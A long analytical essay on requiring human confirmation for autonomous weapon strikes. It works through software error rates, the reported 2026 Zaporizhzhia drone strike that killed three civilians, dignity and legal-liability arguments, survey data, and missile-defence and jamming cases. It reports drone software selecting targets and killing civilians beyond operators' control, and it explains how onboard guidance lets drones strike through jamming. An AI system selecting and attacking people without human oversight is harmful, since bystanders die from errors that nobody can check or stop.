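If clutter doubled f in the town to 0.10 and cut s to 0.70, only one nomination in eight would be correct. A poor picture also hampers the reviewer, so he may not make up for the software's loss of accuracy. But he can usually tell that the picture is poor and refuse to approve a strike for that reason. Designers can make software hold fire when its confidence is low, but a brittle model may give high confidence scores in conditions it was not trained on.

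### What a person may notice

Sari expects that, for the foreseeable future, autonomous weapons will do little more than match objects to a target description, because they carry far less computing power than a headquarters has. Whether a strike is lawful often depends on facts that the description leaves out.

Surrender and injury are the clearest examples. *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (2023), which proposes ways of protecting medical units and wounded soldiers from autonomous weapons, points out that most people whom the law protects carry no emblem, so an attacker has to recognise them from their condition and situation. That can be hard even for a careful observer. A soldier lying still in a ditch may be badly hurt or may be waiting in ambush, and the law protects him only in the first case. A single frame may not show which is true, but an operator who has watched the ditch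 for ten minutes may have seen him fall, or seen a comrade drag him there and leave without him.

Children are easier to recognise when they stand next to an adult in good light than when they are only a few pixels wide. When the image is poor, a person can use other clues, such as the time the school day ends or the way a small figure keeps running back to a larger one. Someone's purpose is even harder to recognise. A man digging beside a road has the same posture whether he is burying a mine or clearing a drain. An operator can look for a drainpipe, ask the nearest patrol, or wait to see what the man does next.

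Markus Reisner, an Austrian colonel, makes the related argument in *AI sama izbrala tarčo, trije mrtvi*, a Slovenian news report, that a drone pilot may hesitate or change his mind at the last moment, even from far away, while an algorithm reacts to the pattern it was looking for, whoever is standing nearby. This is too sweeping, because designers can program a weapon to break off its attack when it detects bystanders. But they can program it only for situations they have thought of, and a pilot can hesitate over one that nobody foresaw.

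### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

The best-known recent case of a reportedly autonomous weapon killing civilians is a strike in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city less than 20 kilometres from the front. On the morning of 6 July 2026 the regional governor said that Russian forces were attacking petrol stations there, according to UNN's *россияне с утра атакуют АЗС в Запорожье, есть пострадавшие* (2026). That evening a drone exploded beside one of them. RegioNews' *Россияне ударили по Запорожью* (2026) gave the first count of two dead and nine wounded, including an eight-year-old boy. The death toll later rose to three: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48.

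The deaths and the place are established. Small Nvidia Jetson Orin computers have also been found in other Russian drones of the same kind. New York Times reporters photographed two of the computers, and Nvidia confirmed what they were. Three days before the strike, *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* (Zakharchenko, 2026) reported that Russia was using an autonomous version of its Molniya drone in large numbers in the region.

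Ukrainian investigators inferred, reasonably, that the drone chose its own target. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the newspaper's investigation, describes their evidence. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and none of the group of about six was transmitting. The computer's unencrypted memory held images of the terrain and code specifying which kinds of object the drone would attack. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* notes that a missing antenna proves little by itself, since a drone can also follow a preprogrammed route. The code is better evidence, because the investigators say the objects it specified included propane tanks.

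The newspaper's article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. The technical findings come from Ukrainian officials and specialists, whose country is a party to the war, and Russia had not publicly acknowledged the strike when Gizmodo's *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* appeared. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at CSIS, called it the first documented case of civilians dying in an attack by a Russian drone with such a system, but according to Rzeczpospolita she added that this depends on the findings holding up. The findings fit her April report, *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026), which listed independent target selection among the behaviours observed in the V2U.

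The strike supports confirmation less than the headlines suggested. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), operators sent the drone to that petrol station, and the software picked a target only on the final stretch. The drone then failed to get round a nearby building and blew up before reaching the station's tanks. Because people had chosen the station, this does not look like a case of software mistaking civilians for fighters. They had chosen others like it, too. Russia destroyed 37 stations belonging to one Ukrainian energy group in the first seven months of 2026, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Russian strike on Ukrnafta petrol station in Dnipropetrovsk region kills two adults* (2026).

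A person had arguably approved this engagement, if the target was the station and the software chose only where to hit it. A rule requiring a second approval on arrival would have returned the decision to the same operators. One of them might have seen the cars at the pumps and called off the attack, or might have steered round the building and hit the propane, possibly killing more people.

The drone had no antenna, so nobody could check what it had found or stop it. Meduza's account of the code mentions objects the drone looked for but no check for people beside them. A confirmation rule would have forbidden this use if the tanks, rather than the station, counted as the target. It would not have stopped a force willing to attack a busy petrol station from using a piloted drone instead.

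### Whether better recognition would make the check needless

Recognition software keeps improving, so the case for human confirmation might be temporary. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) argued that recognising protected symbols, basic signs of surrender and possibly wounded people ranged from easy to difficult but was not impossible. A standard detector had already picked out the red crosses on the tents and lorries of a mobile hospital. The argument is stronger now that models that handle both images and text can describe a scene in words. Alblas and colleagues used one to describe the surroundings in which a classifier fails, though they don't yet consider the method good enough to replace human testers.

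According to the formula, if s stayed at 0.90 and fighters were still 2 per cent of the people in view, f would have to fall from 5 per cent to about 0.1 per cent before 95 per cent of nominations were correct. The software would then flag 180 fighters and ten civilians. The careful reviewer would spare eight of those civilians, compared with 392 before, and let nine fighters go. The objection is right that the check becomes less valuable as the software improves. If fighters were only 0.2 per cent of the people in view, f would have to be ten times lower again to reach the same accuracy.

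A force would also have to know that it had reached that level. To be 95 per cent confident that the software's true error rate is below 0.1 per cent, it would have to test the software on about 3,000 civilians without a mistake. The sample would have to resemble the people, streets and weather of the town where the software would be used. Elke Schwarz and Jessica Dorsey, who teach political theory and law, argue in Asia Times that data from armed conflicts are hard to get and almost always insufficient for settings as varied and changeable as human ones. The data may be sufficient more often as armies collect more video, but a force will have the least for towns it has not yet entered.

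A low error rate per look can also add up to a high one per mission. A drone that circles from dawn until noon may examine the same stallholder a hundred times. If each look carried an independent 0.1 per cent chance of a false alarm, the drone would wrongly flag nearly one civilian in ten. Looks at the same person are not independent, so the real figure would be lower, but the test still has to cover a whole morning rather than one frame.

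People also adapt to the drones' cameras. Residents of Zaporizhzhia have hung plastic sheeting over gas tanks to keep drones from recognising the tanks' shape, according to the Slovenian report. Fighters can disguise their vehicles and clothes too, and may copy whatever the software has learned to ignore. Retraining the software to catch them would tend to raise f for the civilians they imitate.

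Schwarz and Dorsey add that technically accurate targeting can still be unlawful. Software that recognised every armed man without error would also flag a policeman, a farmer guarding his animals, and a fighter on his way to hand in his rifle. A reviewer with the same picture and no other information would do no better, so this argument supports human approval only if the reviewer can find out more.

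Finally, software can outperform people and still benefit from a check by one of them. In the worked example, the software wrongly flags 5 per cent of the civilians it sees, and the reviewer wrongly approves 20 per cent of the civilians put before him. He still removes four-fifths of the software's mistakes, because his errors are partly different. Human operators also have a bad record, but the decision to add a reviewer should rest on how the software performs with and without one, in the same streets and under the same time pressure. A force that wanted to drop the check in a town would need to show that the reviewer caught hardly any of the software's remaining mistakes, or that the delay did more harm than he prevented.

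## The case for confirmation: morality and responsibility

If a force met that standard, the practical argument for confirmation would no longer apply, but many supporters would still want it. Some believe that letting a machine choose whom to kill wrongs those people, even if they are legitimate targets. Others fear that nobody will be held responsible if the machine kills the wrong people.

### Dignity

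In *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, Asaro (2012), a philosopher of technology, distinguishes the empirical question of whether a computer could apply the laws of war as well as a soldier from the moral question of whether it ought to decide who dies, which better software does not settle. He then draws a comparison with the courts. No law fits every case, so somebody has to judge whether a rule suits the case, and the right to due process is essentially a right to question that judgement. Asaro thinks killing in war calls for human judgement for the same reason. He concludes that states and soldiers have a duty not to give a machine the power to start using lethal force unless people have judged each use to be legitimate.

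The comparison with courts is strained, because a soldier in a trench can't question anything before a shell lands on him. In *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life* (2017), Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer and former UN investigator of unlawful killings, draws a closer parallel with the mandatory death penalty. Many lawyers think a legislature violates the right to life if it requires judges to sentence to death everyone who meets certain criteria, because nobody weighs the individual case. A commander who sends out a drone to target whoever matches a description likewise decides in advance to attack people he has never seen.

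Heyns adds that a person whom an algorithm selects becomes an object to be destroyed, with no chance of appealing to the humanity of the other side. Human Rights Watch similarly objects that algorithms reduce people to data points. These arguments apply to fighters as well as civilians, so they are just as strong where no civilians are present, whereas the argument from mistakes is strong only where civilians are nearby.

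Heyns reports a common objection that the victim is dead either way. He gains nothing from a stranger in a control room considering his case first, and he will probably never know it happened. Older weapons also leave people little chance to plead. A gun crew 20 kilometres away fires at a map reference without considering anybody there as an individual, and few people call that an affront to dignity.

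Heyns concedes that most targets in modern war have no real chance of appealing to anyone, but he replies that the hope of mercy has never been wholly absent and that losing it would change the world for everybody. The idea that a person's treatment can matter apart from its effect on him also has a precedent in the laws of war, which forbid soldiers to mutilate the dead, even though the dead gain nothing from the rule.

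Respecting the dead doesn't cause more deaths, however, and a rule requiring confirmation might. Drones firing on their own might, for example, kill 60 civilians in a town where the same drones would kill 100 if people had to approve each shot. Heyns would forbid full autonomy even if it could save many lives. But the 40 extra victims have dignity too, and it is hard to explain to their families why the way other people die should matter more than these 40 deaths. Dignity seems a good reason to prefer human approval when the results are similar, but a weak one when the machine is clearly safer.

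Asaro and Heyns also differ on what dignity requires in practice. Asaro wants a considered human decision for every use of force. Heyns wants somebody to "sign off" on an attack after real thought, but does not require this for every release of force within it. Neither would accept hurried approval. Asaro writes that a badly trained person who has to approve a stream of targets quickly may be "no better than an automaton".

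### The freedom to hold fire

The laws of war permit soldiers to attack enemy fighters but do not oblige them to. In *Programmed to Obey*, Israeli law professors Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) build a different argument on this fact. They assume for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons obey the law at least as well as people do, but object that such weapons would use force to the full extent the law allows, all the time, against every lawful target.

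The main example comes from George Orwell's memoir of the Spanish Civil War, by way of the philosopher Michael Walzer. Orwell saw an enemy soldier running along the top of a trench, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell could lawfully have shot him but did not, partly because a man holding up his trousers looked to him like a fellow creature rather than a "Fascist". Heyns cites Franz Stigler, a German pilot who came upon a crippled American bomber in December 1943 and escorted it to safety instead of shooting it down.

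Soldiers sometimes spare an enemy out of pity and sometimes kill a prisoner out of revenge, while a machine does neither. A case for human approval based on compassion would have to count both kinds of act, and cruelty might well outweigh mercy. Shany and Shereshevsky answer that their argument rests on choice itself rather than the good feelings behind it. While a person decides, neither side's fate is fixed beforehand, and they regard that openness as part of human dignity.

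That reply avoids the counting but does not remove the cruelty. Knowing that the outcome was open will not console the families of murdered prisoners. A better answer is that confirmation can limit what a cruel operator does. If a drone can fire only at people its software has nominated, and only after an operator approves, the operator can spare people but cannot add any. In the town where the software nominated 180 fighters and 490 civilians, the most vengeful operator could at worst approve all 670, the same people the drone would have attacked on its own. This kind of confirmation still allows Orwell's choice and removes one way to commit murder. The protection is lost if the operator can also pick targets himself, or if a cruel commander sets the software's criteria.

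Designers could program some restraint, such as having a drone ignore unarmed soldiers who are washing or asleep, but few would think to include a soldier holding up his trousers. Shany and Shereshevsky accept that a weapon that imitated human restraint would weaken their argument, though they see few signs that states plan to build one. They also accept that other considerations could override their argument if autonomous weapons dramatically reduced suffering.

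Their argument supports confirmation less than it appears to. They define meaningful human control as a person's ability to intervene during the engagement, so a veto would meet their definition. They also require only a formal ability to choose. An officer who feels bound to follow the software's recommendation, and always does, still has that ability, so they do not object to decision-support systems on this ground. Orwell's story suggests that the formal ability is not enough. He held fire because he saw the trousers. An operator who sees a coloured marker and a confidence score for ten seconds is free to refrain, but he sees nothing that would lead him to do so.

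### The responsibility gap

In "Killer Robots" (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that nobody could fairly be blamed for a war crime committed by a truly autonomous weapon. He considered the programmers, the commander and the machine itself. The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon would sometimes attack the wrong people, and they cannot foresee every choice of a machine that learns. The commander who sent it did not choose the target, and has less control over the result the more the machine decides for itself. Punishing the machine would be meaningless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow thought that fighting justly requires somebody to be responsible for each death, so he concluded that using such weapons would be wrong. He compared them to child soldiers, who act too independently for adults to control them fully but are not responsible enough to be blamed.

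The argument depends on how independent the machine is. Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, notes that perhaps the strongest definition of an autonomous system requires it to be a moral agent responsible for its own actions. Current weapons are far from meeting that definition. They match objects to a description, and a commander who knows how often the match fails can foresee the kind of mistake they will make, though not the particular victim. If he sends one over a crowded town, blaming him for the deaths is no more unfair than blaming a driver who speeds past a school and hits a child, even though the driver did not know which child would run out.

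Governments reply that commanders and states remain answerable for what autonomous weapons do, a principle they have also put into the Geneva texts. This reply is sound when somebody took an unreasonable risk. It is less convincing when everyone behaved reasonably and the weapon failed in a way that testing had not revealed. A commander can still accept responsibility in the military sense, by explaining what happened and perhaps losing his post, but few would call him guilty.

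Civilians already die in war without anyone facing trial, even when no autonomous weapon is involved. In October 2015 an American gunship destroyed a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The crew had mistaken it for a building held by the Taliban. People had chosen and approved the target. The US military disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges, because it concluded that nobody had meant to hit a hospital. Human confirmation therefore does not guarantee a trial, but it can provide a person who had the chance to stop the attack, and whom investigators can ask why they did not.

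### The moral crumple zone

Having a person responsible for approving each strike can also shield others from blame. The American anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this danger in "Moral Crumple Zones" (2019). She argued that the human operator of a highly automated system can absorb the blame for a failure, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash, and so protect the technology and the organisation behind it.

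One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but its indicator light in the control room went out as though the valve had closed, because the light showed only that the signal to close had been sent. The operators acted on what they saw, and much of the blame fell on them. Another case is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had little practice doing because of automation. They made serious errors, but the design of the system had helped create the situation they were in.

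An operator who approves targets nominated by software is in a similar position. He did not write the software, choose its threshold or decide how many seconds he would get, but his name is on the approval. A rule that only requires somebody to press a button could therefore obscure responsibility by drawing attention away from the people who made the button the only safeguard. Asaro similarly argues that we blame people less for decisions they make without time or information, and that it is irresponsible to design systems that force such decisions on them.

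### Who could be liable for a wrong approval

Suppose software flags a man in a market as a fighter carrying a launcher. The operator's commander has given him 30 seconds to decide. He watches the clip and approves the strike in time. The missile kills the man, who was a plumber carrying a pipe, and a woman at the next stall.

Guilt for a war crime depends first on what the accused had in mind. Under the Rome Statute of 1998, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), a person must generally act with "intent and knowledge". The person must mean to do the act, and must either mean to cause the consequence or know that it will follow in the ordinary course of events. In their 2014 judgment on the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga, the court's appeal judges interpreted this knowledge as virtual certainty that the consequence will follow. The relevant crimes are intentionally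 directing an attack against civilians and launching an attack knowing that it will cause civilian harm clearly excessive in relation to the military advantage. The United States, Russia and Israel are not parties to the statute but have their own war crimes laws.

The operator would almost certainly not be guilty of a war crime. He thought the plumber was a fighter, and a mistake of fact is a defence if it means that the accused lacked the required intent or knowledge. His position is worse if he noticed that the "launcher" looked like a pipe and approved the strike anyway. In the 2003 case of the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that recklessness could be enough for the crime of attacking civilians, but the ICC's stricter wording probably excludes it. Carelessness alone is not a war crime under either test, but it may still be an offence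 under military law. American soldiers, for example, can face a court martial for neglecting their duties.

The commander can be liable in two ways. One is for his own acts, including setting the 30-second limit. Suppose he knows that only 27 per cent of nominations are correct, as in the town described earlier, and that his operators approve nearly all of them. A single approved strike has a 73 per cent chance of hitting a civilian, which is far from virtual certainty, but over five independent strikes the chance of hitting at least one civilian rises to about 99.9 per cent. A prosecutor could argue that the commander knew civilians would die in the ordinary course of events. It is uncertain whether judges would combine separate strikes like this, and they would also have to find that he had directed attacks against civilians or expected clearly excessive harm.

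The other way is command responsibility, which covers superiors who fail to prevent or punish crimes by their forces. It has a lower mental threshold, since under the Rome Statute a military commander is liable if he should have known what was happening. But somebody under his command must have committed a crime, and neither software nor an operator who makes an honest mistake has done so. Splitting the decision among people who each know too little can therefore protect the commander, who is best placed to see a pattern of civilian deaths. Each report of such deaths that reaches him makes it harder for him to claim he was unaware, so much depends on what the force records.

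The developer is less directly involved in the crime. To convict an engineer of assisting it, the ICC would need proof that he acted for the purpose of making it easier. A civil claim doesn't require proof of that purpose, but in the United States suppliers have a defence against claims over faulty design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned of dangers it knew about. A company that hid how often its software made errors in crowded streets would lose that defence.

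The state is the easiest party to hold responsible, because nobody has to prove a guilty mind. Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a party to a conflict is responsible for all acts of its armed forces and must pay compensation for violations if the case demands it. A reasonable mistake after every feasible check is not a violation, but it probably is one if a commander cut the check to 30 seconds when the plumber was not about to leave. The article sets out no procedure for the plumber's family to bring a claim, and states often deny fault or pay without admitting it. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Victims’ Rights*, a master's thesis at Lund University, Rinaudo (2026) concludes that human control can help preserve victims' access to remedies but cannot secure it alone.

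If the drone had attacked without approval, the operator would not appear in this account, but the rest would hardly change. The main legal gain from confirmation is therefore modest, since it adds one more person who may have known something. This gain is real if the operator had the time and information to know it, but otherwise confirmation mostly adds someone to blame.

### What the public thinks

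Public opinion has some bearing on the law as well as on politics. The Martens clause, which is more than a century old and reappears in Additional Protocol I, invokes "the dictates of the public conscience" in cases that treaties do not cover. Lawyers disagree about how much legal effect it has. Shany and Shereshevsky think it might support a requirement of human control, though they would prefer a new rule.

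*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports an online survey of 9,000 people, 1,000 in each of nine countries, conducted between January and March 2026. Respondents rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). In every country, the lowest rating went to an AI-controlled defence system that detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention. Respondents also rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that machines should never decide about life and death without human control.

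| Country | Autonomous defence system | AI that identifies targets for air strikes | Machines should never decide without human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 3.89 | 4.67 | 6.13 |
| Germany | 4.15 | 4.92 | 6.17 |
| Finland | 4.22 | 4.93 | 6.12 |
| United States | 4.31 | 4.85 | 6.05 |
| France | 4.42 | 5.03 | 6.12 |
| Italy | 4.65 | 5.04 | 6.14 |
| Spain | 4.87 | 5.22 | 6.09 |
| China | 4.98 | 5.41 | 5.49 |
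| Taiwan | 5.06 | 5.38 | 5.71 |

Only the British average was on the disapproving side of 4, the midpoint of the 1-to-7 scale. Yet people in every country agreed, mostly strongly, with a principle that seems to rule the system out. The wording may partly explain this. The question described a defence system on a battlefield and mentioned no civilians, so some respondents may have pictured something like the warship's gun. Jungherr and colleagues expect that respondents would have opposed an offensive weapon more.

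Principled opposition to lethal autonomy also had a weaker association with support for the autonomous system than general attitudes to technology did. A one-standard-deviation increase in how beneficial people thought AI was for society was associated with about 0.74 points more support, while the same increase in principled opposition was associated with 0.17 points less. The averages probably overstate support a little, because people with stronger principled objections were more likely to answer none of the six questions. In France 28.5 per cent of respondents said they could not judge any of them.

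Comparisons between countries are approximate, since people in different places may use the scale differently. The survey also left out Ukraine, Russia and Israel, where many people have direct experience of these weapons. None of its six questions covered a drone searching for fighters in a crowd, or whether a person who approves a strike should have more than a few seconds to do it.

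## The case against confirmation: speed, jamming and human error

Opponents of a confirmation rule seldom deny the value of human judgement, but they object that waiting for it can be fatal when a missile is seconds away, that an enemy can jam the radio link an operator needs, and that people also kill civilians by mistake. Most of these objections are weaker in a place like the market town, where civilians are nearby and nothing is about to hit the attacker, though cities under drone attack are an important exception.

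### How many missiles one person can approve

Suppose a missile flies towards a warship at 700 metres a second, about twice the speed of sound, and the ship's radar first detects it 25 kilometres away. It will arrive in about 36 seconds, but the crew has less time than that to decide. The radar has to follow the object for a few seconds before anyone can tell what it is. The crew also wants to destroy the missile at least 3.5 kilometres out, so that the wreckage doesn't hit the ship, and an interceptor as fast as the missile needs five seconds to fly that far. These figures are illustrative.

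| Part of the budget | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Missile's flight over 25 kilometres | 36 |
| Its last 3.5 kilometres, too close to the ship | −5 |
| Interceptor's flight | −5 |
| Tracking and identification | −6 |
| Left for approval | 20 |

At six seconds each, one officer can approve shots at three missiles in 20 seconds. If the enemy fires four at once, he will not get to the last one. A second officer raises the number to six, provided the two never pick the same missile. Seeing the missiles earlier also helps. If the radar detects them at 40 kilometres, a single officer has 41 seconds and can approve six shots. At 15 kilometres he has about five seconds, which isn't enough for one.

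American destroyer crews had similarly little time in the Red Sea in early 2024, when the Houthis, a Yemeni militia, were firing at ships. In Rev's *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks*, a transcript of a CBS report, Vice Admiral Brad Cooper said that a destroyer's captain had about 9 to 15 seconds to decide whether to shoot down a ballistic missile. One captain, Justin Smith, could see such missiles one to two minutes away, so other steps must have taken up most of that time. An officer who took 9 to 15 seconds over each missile in the example could approve only one or two. The captains still made these decisions, and four American ships shot down more than a dozen ballistic missiles. Sometimes a Houthi surveillance drone appeared five or ten minutes before an attack, which gave the crews a hint of what was coming. Human confirmation can therefore work against a few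 missiles at a time, but not against a large salvo.

According to the United Nations transcript, Singapore's delegate objected to Ireland's proposed wording in Geneva by citing air defence, where threats arrive within seconds and a person is unlikely to have "the cognitive ability or the capacity to intervene meaningfully". This argument applies equally to a veto and to confirmation, since both take time. The delegate also argued that constant human control contradicts the notion of autonomy. That is true, but a government that wants to limit autonomy would not see it as an objection.

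Supporters of confirmation can accept the practical point because missile defence rarely takes place among civilians. A rule that covers only places where civilians may be present would let a warship on the open sea fire without approval. An officer who is sure that everything in a salvo is a missile can also approve shots at all of it at once, which takes about as long as approving one shot. Both answers work less well where airliners share the sky or the missiles are heading for a city.

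### Drones over a city

Russia launched at least 57,549 long-range drones at Ukraine between January and October 2026, or about 190 a day, according to *How the battle for Ukraine's skies changed in 2026* (2026). More of them have been jet-powered since the summer. Ukraine intercepted about 55 per cent of the 2,730 jet-powered drones that Russia launched in September. In early December Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, put the rate at 80 per cent or more, according to Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says* (2026). The United Nations counted 95 per cent more civilian deaths in October than in October 2025.

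In this setting, slow approval can lead to civilian deaths. For each percentage point that delay took off the interception rate, about 27 more of September's jet-powered drones would have got through.

Officers have more time than at sea, however. The newer jet-powered drones fly at 500 to 600 kilometres an hour, according to Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* (2026), and at the higher speed a drone takes 150 seconds to cover 25 kilometres. If tracking takes 30 seconds and the interceptor's flight another 60, an officer has a minute left and can approve ten shots at six seconds each. Fifty drones arriving together would need five officers. Keeping that many ready every night in every city would take a lot of people, but it is possible.

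Approval need not add much delay to each shot. In combat over the Kharkiv region, Ukrainian forces have tried out an interceptor drone that automates 95 per cent of the work. Mykhailo Fedorov, then the defence minister, said the operator selects the target with one click and the drone then flies to it and homes in by itself. The operator needs little time to assess a large object flying towards a city at 500 kilometres an hour.

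Confirmation here mainly protects people in the air. Ukraine closed its skies to airliners in 2022, but according to Drapatyi its F-16s shoot down 40 per cent of the jet-powered drones, so its own pilots fly among the targets. Confirmation does less for people on the ground, because wreckage falls on them whether or not the interception was correct. For a city under heavy attack, the case for letting defences fire without human confirmation of each shot is strong, as long as they can fire only at objects in the air and somebody has made sure that no friendly aircraft are among them. A city with a working airport could not rely on its skies being clear of friendly aircraft, because an airliner might stray into a raid.

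### How a drone attacks through jamming

A remote-controlled drone sends video to its pilot and receives steering commands by radio. A jammer transmits noise on the frequencies that carry the commands. Radio signals weaken with the square of the distance, and the jammer is usually near whatever it protects, so it has the advantage as the drone approaches. If a drone is ten kilometres from its pilot and 500 metres from a jammer of equal power, the noise it receives is 400 times as strong as the commands. The pilot therefore tends to lose control of the drone just before it hits.

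Onboard guidance lets a drone finish an attack after losing its link to the pilot. While the link still works, the pilot marks a vehicle on the screen. Software on the drone then tracks the vehicle through the camera and steers towards it. According to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, the range at which Ukrainian drones can recognise a target has grown from 300 metres to about one kilometre on average in combat, and up to two in the best conditions.

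CSIS also reports that autonomous navigation raises the success rate of strikes from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent, so that one or two drones can often achieve what would otherwise take eight or nine. The study draws on interviews with Ukrainian officials and manufacturers, who have reason to be optimistic. CSIS notes that the forces expect a drone to land within a "reasonable radius" rather than on an exact point. That hardly matters on an empty road, but in a market the radius would include bystanders.

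In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI, a small fraction of the nearly two million drones it built that year. Bondar, the CSIS analyst, estimated that its armed forces aimed to have AI guidance in at least half of the drones they bought in 2025, or about a million, according to Breaking Defense (2025). Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, dates the large-scale use of AI targeting to 2025 for short-range drones and to 2026 for the longer-range ones that attack supply lines.

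Jamming is a weaker objection to confirmation than these figures suggest, because a pilot who marks a truck has approved that engagement. The drone needs the link only until the pilot marks the target. With the Ukrainian TFL-1, a person chooses the target and the drone can carry on alone if it loses the link, according to *How Ukraine’s Drone Innovation Reversed Russia’s Momentum* (Horowitz, Dumbacher and Kahn, 2026). The pilot gives up the chance to call off the attack during the last kilometre, which a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers in 36 seconds.

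If the link fails before the pilot has marked anything, holding fire means missing a target, and the same link may work tomorrow. Drones can also avoid radio altogether by trailing a fibre-optic cable that carries the video and the commands. CEPA's *Ukraine’s AI Drones Hunt the Enemy* describes these simpler drones as still dominating the battlefield while units wait for AI-enabled ones to improve. According to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year’s fiber-optic drone total to Front*, the army received nearly as many of them in less than four months as in the whole previous year. A cable would make the jamming argument largely irrelevant in a market town a few kilometres from the pilot.

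A drone that holds fire can still cause harm, since it has to go somewhere. Horowitz and colleagues mention a Ukrainian sea drone that veered off course because of electronic warfare and exploded in a Romanian port. A force that doesn't want its drones to attack after losing their link also has to make sure they come home or destroy themselves where they can't hurt anyone.

### When the machine also picks the target

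If the target is beyond the reach of any cable and jamming blocks the radio link for the whole approach, the pilot cannot mark it. The force must then either give up the attack or let the drone choose the target.

The American-made Hornet loitering munition flies more than 200 kilometres. Ukraine used more than 10,000 of them against targets in Russia in the three months to early September 2026, most with AI guidance and targeting, according to a defence source cited by Rozouvan (2026) in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*. Teslova (2026), in *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*, quotes Nick Brown, a weapons expert at the defence publisher Janes, as saying that Ukraine can launch hundreds towards a rough area over 100 miles away and use AI to direct them onto Russian military targets "as they find them".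 On that description, operators authorise the strikes in advance and the drone selects the specific target.

RSIS's *Intermediate-Range Strike Drones* (2026), however, calls the Hornet's guidance semi-autonomous, and a Russian security source told the state agency Tass that most of the drones striking Russia follow programmed routes. Operators may use the same drone in several ways. According to the CSIS study, engagement decisions remained firmly with people, but Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reported that Ukrainian quadcopters had killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024. Fedorov also said Ukraine had recently tested a fully autonomous system against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea.

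The military gain seems real. RSIS counts 130 strikes on Russian supply vehicles in May 2026 that analysts could assess, continuing a rise that began in January. That month, for the first time in years, Russia lost more territory than it gained. The timing doesn't prove that the drones caused the loss, but an army struggles to advance without fuel and shells. These drones are still a small part of the war by number. UA.News' *Since the beginning of the year, the defense forces have struck* (2026) gives monthly defence ministry figures that add up to about 679,000 verified drone strikes of all kinds from June to August. The 10,000 Hornets would make up about 1.5 per cent of that total even if every one had hit something.

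Errors also become harder to catch when a drone loses its link to its operators. Heorhii Volkov, who commands a Ukrainian drone unit, told CEPA that trees can confuse the software and that it sometimes mistakes the glint of a puddle for a vehicle, so his operators double-check its target locks. They could not do this for a drone 150 kilometres away without a link. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warned that a system error during a 200-kilometre flight could turn a drone into a threat to friendly forces or civilians. Armoured vehicles are easy to classify, but an army supply van may look just like a civilian one.

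Requiring confirmation on every road would therefore stop much of a campaign that seems to be working. Without confirmation, the baker's safety depends on the software's error rate and how carefully somebody chose the stretch of road. A force could limit the drones to roads that civilians no longer use, but in an occupied region it may not know which roads those are.

### People as the weaker judge

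Opponents of confirmation also argue that people approve terrible mistakes. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655, an airliner on its way from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, and killed all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. Its crew took the airliner for an F-14 fighter descending towards them, and the captain approved the shot about seven minutes after the airliner took off. The ship's computers had recorded the airliner climbing, and it was sending a civilian transponder code. American military investigators concluded that stress and fixation on the task might have played a major role, and that crew members had unconsciously distorted the data to fit the attack they expected. The investigators called this "scenario fulfillment".

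In Kabul on 29 August 2021, American analysts had far more time to decide. They followed a Toyota for about eight hours, mistook the water containers its driver was loading for explosives, and approved a drone strike. It killed Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation, and nine members of his family, seven of them children. The analysts were looking for another attacker after a suicide bomber at the airport had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans three days earlier. The US Air Force's inspector general found confirmation bias and poor communication but no violation of the law. He also found that a child was visible on the video two minutes before the launch.

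A bombing three days earlier can lead a human operator to expect another attack, but it does not bias software in this way. Shin-Shin Hua, a Cambridge researcher whom Winter cites in JURIST, regards autonomous weapons as strong candidates to replace human operators because the weapons can base decisions on large amounts of data. Winter considers this a minority view among scholars.

Neither case shows that software would have done better. A program that fired at any unidentified aircraft approaching the ship without answering radio warnings would also have shot down the airliner, whose pilots did not answer. The captain of the USS Sides, an American frigate nearby, watched the same aircraft and judged that it was no threat. In Kabul, the analysts had intelligence about a white Toyota, and software that searched for one would have found Ahmadi's. Two disasters also can't show how often people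 err, and armed forces don't publish error rates for human and automatic decisions in comparable conditions.

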